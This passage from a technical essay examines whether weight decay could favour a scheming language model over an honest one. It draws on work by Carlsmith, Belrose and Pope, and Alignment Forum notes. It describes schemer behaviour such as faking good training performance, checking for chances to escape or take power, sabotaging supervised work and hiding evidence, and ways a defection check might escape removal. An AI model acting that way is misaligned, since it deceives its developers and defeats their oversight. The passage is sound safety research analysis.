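Memorization can still help a model trained in one pass. In the in-context experiments, no sequence ever repeated, but the default dataset had only 32,000 images, and each appeared hundreds of thousands of times in different sequences, so memorizing their labels was useful. Facts and phrases also recur across documents, so a language model can face a choice between recalling a fact and reading it from the context. One-pass training does remove the choice that grokking depends on, between learning a rule and memorizing the answers to examples that will return unchanged.

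Language data could also slow such a switch. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning faded more slowly when there were more classes or when a few classes were common and many were rare, as in language. The uneven class frequencies also made it peak later. In-context learning faded more slowly in wider models too, apparently because the strategies competed less for space.

Pretraining as a whole does not reach the near-zero loss of the modular addition runs. In those runs, both circuits answered every training example correctly, so the loss could fall further only through greater confidence. Every step also used the same examples, so there was no batch noise to disturb the slow effect of weight decay. A language model can't predict most tokens with certainty, and its loss stays at around 2 or more in the billion-weight runs described earlier. Two mechanisms could do equally well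 on tokens that are almost certain, such as the second half of a familiar name, but gradients from all the other text would keep changing any weights the mechanisms share.

Decay is also weaker relative to the gradients. At λ = 0.1, a weight needs only a tenth as much support from the loss to stay in place as it does at λ = 1, so a mechanism that decay would have removed in the small runs could survive.

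Varma and colleagues expect their concepts of circuits, efficiency and learning speed to apply in realistic settings, but they don't expect the sharp switch to occur there. Modular addition has a fast, inefficient group of circuits and a slow, efficient one, and none in between. Language modelling needs many circuits that each handle part of the task, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and speed. Efficiency is also less well defined when no circuit predicts the training data perfectly.

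Post-training is closer to the conditions of grokking in that it may repeat a small set of examples that the model can fit closely. But total decay in the earlier fine-tuning example is only about 0.001, compared with 12.6 for the switch in modular addition. As fresh text runs short, frontier models may be pretrained for many epochs on a limited corpus, which would combine repeated examples with substantial decay. Of the frontier settings, this is the one where a grokking-like switch driven by decay seems most plausible.

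## Could weight decay decide between a scheming model and an honest one?

In the modular addition and in-context learning experiments, researchers knew both mechanisms and could measure each one. The experiments described so far include no such pair for scheming. The case that weight decay would choose between a schemer and an honest model therefore rests on assumptions, which the earlier results can test. An honest model here means one that performs well in training because it pursues the goal its developers intended. The argument needs four things to be true of the same two models:

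- they fit the training data equally well but differ in weight norm;
- weight decay favours the one with the lower norm;
- after both mechanisms become available, enough decay remains to move the weights from one to the other; and
- no loss difference, noise or ridge of higher loss prevents the move.

Weight decay might favour scheming if schemers have simpler goals, but if they carry machinery that training never uses, decay might remove that machinery.

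### Which model has the smaller norm?

Carlsmith estimates that a schemer needs at most 50 fewer parameters than a non-schemer to point at its goal, which is 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the weights in a trillion-weight model. If each weight has a magnitude of 0.02, saving 50 weights lowers the squared norm by 0.02, out of a total of 400 million. A single extra weight of 0.15 in the schemer's pointer would more than cancel that advantage.

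A schemer also has to do more reasoning, and Carlsmith lists three kinds. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. It has to check often and accurately for real opportunities to escape or take power, even though its developers may stage fake ones. It can also choose to sabotage its work under supervision and hide the evidence. Carlsmith mainly counts these as extra computation, but a few extra weights would be enough to cancel what the schemer's simpler goal saves. If a model's layers pass along signals of 4,000 numbers, one extra neuron can have 4,000 input weights, 80 times that saving.

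Some critics conclude that counting parameters weighs against schemers, because every extra computation uses weights that another network could leave free. The usual reply is that any model has to work out what good performance requires, and a schemer may be able to deduce this from general knowledge instead of storing it separately. This reply holds only if the deduction uses weights that the model already needs for other tasks.

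Carlsmith's best guess is that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. He imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and supposes that deciding to play along takes ten of them. That is 0.1% of the computation, while the simpler goal would need at most 0.0001% fewer parameters, and he thinks both differences could easily be lost in the noise. But weight decay acts on weights, not computation, so ten steps that reuse existing weights add nothing to the norm. Any disadvantage from those steps would have to show up in the loss.

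### Low norm and short programs

Simplicity arguments for scheming often concern program length, but weight decay doesn't reduce program length. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post from 2022, disputes the assumption that training favours short programs. Program length doesn't measure running time, whereas gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network that does a fixed amount of computation, such as 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. A short program that searches through many options uses that computation for searching, and a bulky collection of heuristics may do better.

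One commenter on the post argues that gradient descent finds functions with a low function norm, not a short description. The function norm measures how large a function is. In a linear model, it can be defined as the smallest weight norm that produces the function. A program that prints 1,000 is almost as short as one that prints 1, but a linear model needs weights a thousand times as large to output 1,000 as to output 1.

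Weight norm and program length do agree in one idealized setting. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their weights at a fixed precision. Let K be a function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat proved that the smallest squared weight norm with which such a transformer can compute the function, in units of the smallest non-zero weight squared, approaches K/log₂K as K grows. The log₂K factor appears because a non-zero weight carries information mainly through its position in the network, which takes about log₂K bits to specify.

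The theorem is too imprecise to distinguish models that differ by 50 parameters. If K is a trillion bits, a difference of 50 bits changes the minimum by about one weight of the smallest size, while the error term in one of the proof's two bounds is about 25 billion bits. The result also covers only the global optimum, the best setting among networks of every size, whereas weight decay in a real run starts from the current weights. The theorem applies even less directly to AdamW, whose decay penalizes a weight less when its gradients are small.

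### Parts of a schemer that training uses

A scheming model constantly reasons about how to do well in training. If its good answers depend on that reasoning, gradients maintain the weights behind it, as they do for grammar, and weight decay can't erase them unless something else does the same job.

An honest motive could produce the same behavior in training as a scheming one. If a model has some of each, the loss depends only on what they produce together, as it does with the tag reader and the word reader, and decay can slowly shift weight from one to the other. Carlsmith also mentions that a model might store the conclusion "do well in training" directly, and that training might then keep the conclusion and drop the goal that led to it. The schemer's goal would no longer be needed, and decay would erase it if enough of the run remained.

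### Parts that training never uses

A scheming model's plan for defecting, or the check that triggers it, may never affect an answer during training. *Training Trace Priors*, a set of working notes on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, proposes penalizing models for parts like these. In a circuit of on/off gates, for example, the penalty would apply to any gate that had not produced both outputs some minimum number of times in training. A deceptive model needs something that specifies when and how to defect, and if that part ran in training, it would raise the loss and training would move on to a better model. *Training Trace Priors* estimates that such penalties provide only a few bits of pressure against deception.

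A commenter asked whether ordinary weight decay might already do this, since a model has to use its weights or lose them.

The other side replied that a model could escape by using every weight for ordinary work. The check for deployment could run in a different part of the network for each input, so no weight would stay unused for long. The commenter answered that choosing the part would itself take weights, and asked what would push training towards such an elaborate arrangement unless the model deliberately manipulated its own training. The other side gave an example that needs no deliberate hiding, in which a model learns a general interpreter, a repeated mechanism that carries out the steps of an internal program. The part of the network that handles the check would then depend on how long earlier loops had run.

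Another commenter doubted that deception needs separate machinery. A network trained only on sums of single digits in ascending order, such as 3 + 7, may still answer 10 + 2 correctly, possibly by using the same algorithm. Deceptive behaviour could likewise come from ordinary reasoning applied to a new situation.

The proposal is sound for weights that only the check or the plan uses, if they form early enough. A total decay of about 2.3 shrinks such weights to a tenth of their size. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's pretraining, they would have to form before about 26 trillion of the 45 trillion tokens. The plan can fail before its weights disappear, because a signal that passes through three unsupported matrices is weakened by each of them. Weights that formed when that run moved to million-token sequences keep 58% of their size, which leaves 20% of the signal. But if the plan forms during reinforcement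 learning, where 10,000 typical steps remove 0.1% of a weight, nearly all of the signal remains.

The reply is sound for the parts of the check that other tasks also use. Judging whether anyone is watching, predicting consequences and making plans all help with ordinary tasks, so gradients would maintain them. Perhaps only the link between recognizing an opportunity and acting on it is unique to the schemer. Decay would erase that link at the usual rate, however few weights it contains.

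The link doesn't have to exist as separate weights, though. A model that works out what would best serve its goal in each situation could use the same weights to conclude that it should do well in training and defect elsewhere. Carlsmith makes a similar point, that a model can rederive the decision to play along whenever it needs to. Weight decay would then have nothing unused to remove.

The effect of weight decay also depends on what the model does when the check fails. Suppose the model behaves well by default and defects only when a detector fires. If decay weakens the detector, the model defects less often, but the loss stays the same, so no gradient repairs the detector. Now suppose the model tends to defect and a detector for training holds it back. Weakening this detector would let bad behaviour through, so gradients would restore the detector. Decay could still shrink the tendency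 and the detector together, because the loss depends only on the two cancelling out, unless the tendency came from weights that the model needs for other work.

Gradients may also act on a dormant plan before decay does. If the plan slightly disturbs ordinary answers, and these disturbances produce the only gradients on its weights, AdamW scales those small gradients up to steps nearly as large as the learning rate η. At η = 0.0001, AdamW would remove a weight of 0.02 in about 200 steps, compared with a decay time of 100,000 steps at λ = 0.1. A small but consistent benefit would protect the weight just as strongly.

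### What is a gap of fifty weights worth?

Suppose a schemer and an honest model have exactly the same loss, and the honest model's goal needs 50 more weights of size 0.02. Weight decay shrinks every weight at the same relative rate, so having only 50 extra weights doesn't slow it.

But the gap has to stand out from gradient noise. Together the 50 weights amount to a distance of 0.14, about six times the noise floor of 0.022. After nearly two decay times without support, the pattern therefore shrinks to the level of the noise. The model's total norm would hardly change, because noise keeps unsupported weights at about the size they had before.

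Fifty is also Carlsmith's upper limit. If one goal needed just one more weight of 0.02 than the other, the noise would hide the difference from the start. By the earlier formula for a loss-neutral direction, decay would make the goal without the extra weight only about 1.5 times as likely as the other.

A tiny difference in loss would be enough to reverse the outcome. If a batch's gradient again has norm 1, spread evenly over a trillion weights, the penalty on the honest model's 50 extra weights is equivalent to a loss increase of about 10⁻⁹. The honest model would make up for this by giving the correct token 1% more probability on one token in ten million. The schemer's extra reasoning could easily raise its loss by more than that. If using 0.1% of its computation for this reasoning raised a loss of 2 by one part in a million, the effect would be 2,000 times as strong as that of weight decay.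 The schemer could equally have the lower loss, and weight decay would be just as unable to offset the difference.

Training data can change a model's dispositions by far more than this. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from 9% to 45%, depending on the text. The scores don't measure scheming, but they suggest that ordinary pretraining text produces gradients on the dispositions that separate the two models, which makes an exact tie less likely.

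### Can the weights get from one model to the other?

Weight decay can't move training from the scheming model to the honest one, or the reverse, if every path between them crosses a ridge where the loss rises faster than the weight decay penalty falls. This holds even if one model has a smaller weight norm.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) looked for such barriers between image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They trained some networks on images with a small added box whose position indicated the label, and others on the same images without boxes. The first group relied on the box and the second on the image itself. The loss rose along the straight line between the weights of a network from one group and those of a network from the other, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match. But they easily found curved paths along which the loss stayed low.

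A barrier on the straight line between two mechanisms therefore doesn't mean that no low-loss path connects them. But the researchers found the curves by optimizing them between two known endpoints, whereas weight decay only moves the weights in the direction that lowers their norm at the current point. It won't follow a path that begins with a rise in norm. Lubana and colleagues also concluded that simple fine-tuning on new data can leave a network relying on a misleading cue like the box, so a mechanism from pretraining may outlast later training on clean data.

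Training can take a long time to reach a lower-norm solution even when an open path leads steadily down to it. In the four-weight version of the French example, where a = a₁·a₂ and b = b₁·b₂, gradient descent with decay favours the tag reader, and the norm falls all the way from the word reader to the tag reader. But the gradient on a₁ is proportional to a₂, and the gradient on a₂ is proportional to a₁, so if both are zero, they stay there. If both start at the noise floor of 0.022, they grow by a factor of at most e per decay time and need about 3.8 decay times to get halfway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's full pretraining is long enough for that, with a total decay of 9, but the part after the move to million-token sequences is too short, with a total decay of 0.54.

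If decay could move weights freely among solutions, it would also change which goals schemers have. Carlsmith points out that strong selection for simple goals, regardless of the path that training takes, should produce the simplest long-term goal available. For example, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen. He is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that the path can be ignored. The same pressure towards simplicity would push an honest model's goal towards a simpler proxy.

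### Do counting arguments show what training selects?

Much of the case for scheming rests on a counting argument. Many goals would lead a model to scheme and few would make it perform well honestly, so training seems more likely to find a schemer. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the inference that schemers are more likely because they are more numerous. They trace it to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any.

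Their main example is a network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems out of 100 million. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers get the rest wrong, so by the same reasoning the network should fail on new problems. In practice, networks generalize. They also note that some networks fit the training data but fail on new data, and that these are often close in weight space to the ones training finds. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, far below Carlsmith's estimate of about 25%.

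Carlsmith replied that his preferred version of the counting argument only expresses uncertainty. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and one Indian one, we can reasonably guess that a stranger went to a Chinese restaurant. We learn little about his taste in food from the fact that he once chose golf over the town's many cinemas. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against schemers only if it reveals a preference that schemers fail to satisfy. One obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, but that might favour schemers. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about which solutions training favours could quickly outweigh any counting argument.

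Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of that kind. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning about when to defect harder to learn. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to switch behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. Carlsmith did not assess these points in his reply. Neither effect depends on weight decay. Teney (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that even networks with random weights tend to compute functions of a particular complexity. The architecture sets this complexity, which is often low, so part of the bias towards simple functions exists before weight decay acts.

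An argument from weight decay avoids the objection to counting arguments because it relies on a specific mechanism that selects between solutions, instead of inferring one from the number of solutions. Anyone making the argument must still show that weight decay favors either the scheming model or the honest one. In the modular addition experiments, which circuit weight decay favored depended on the amount of training data.
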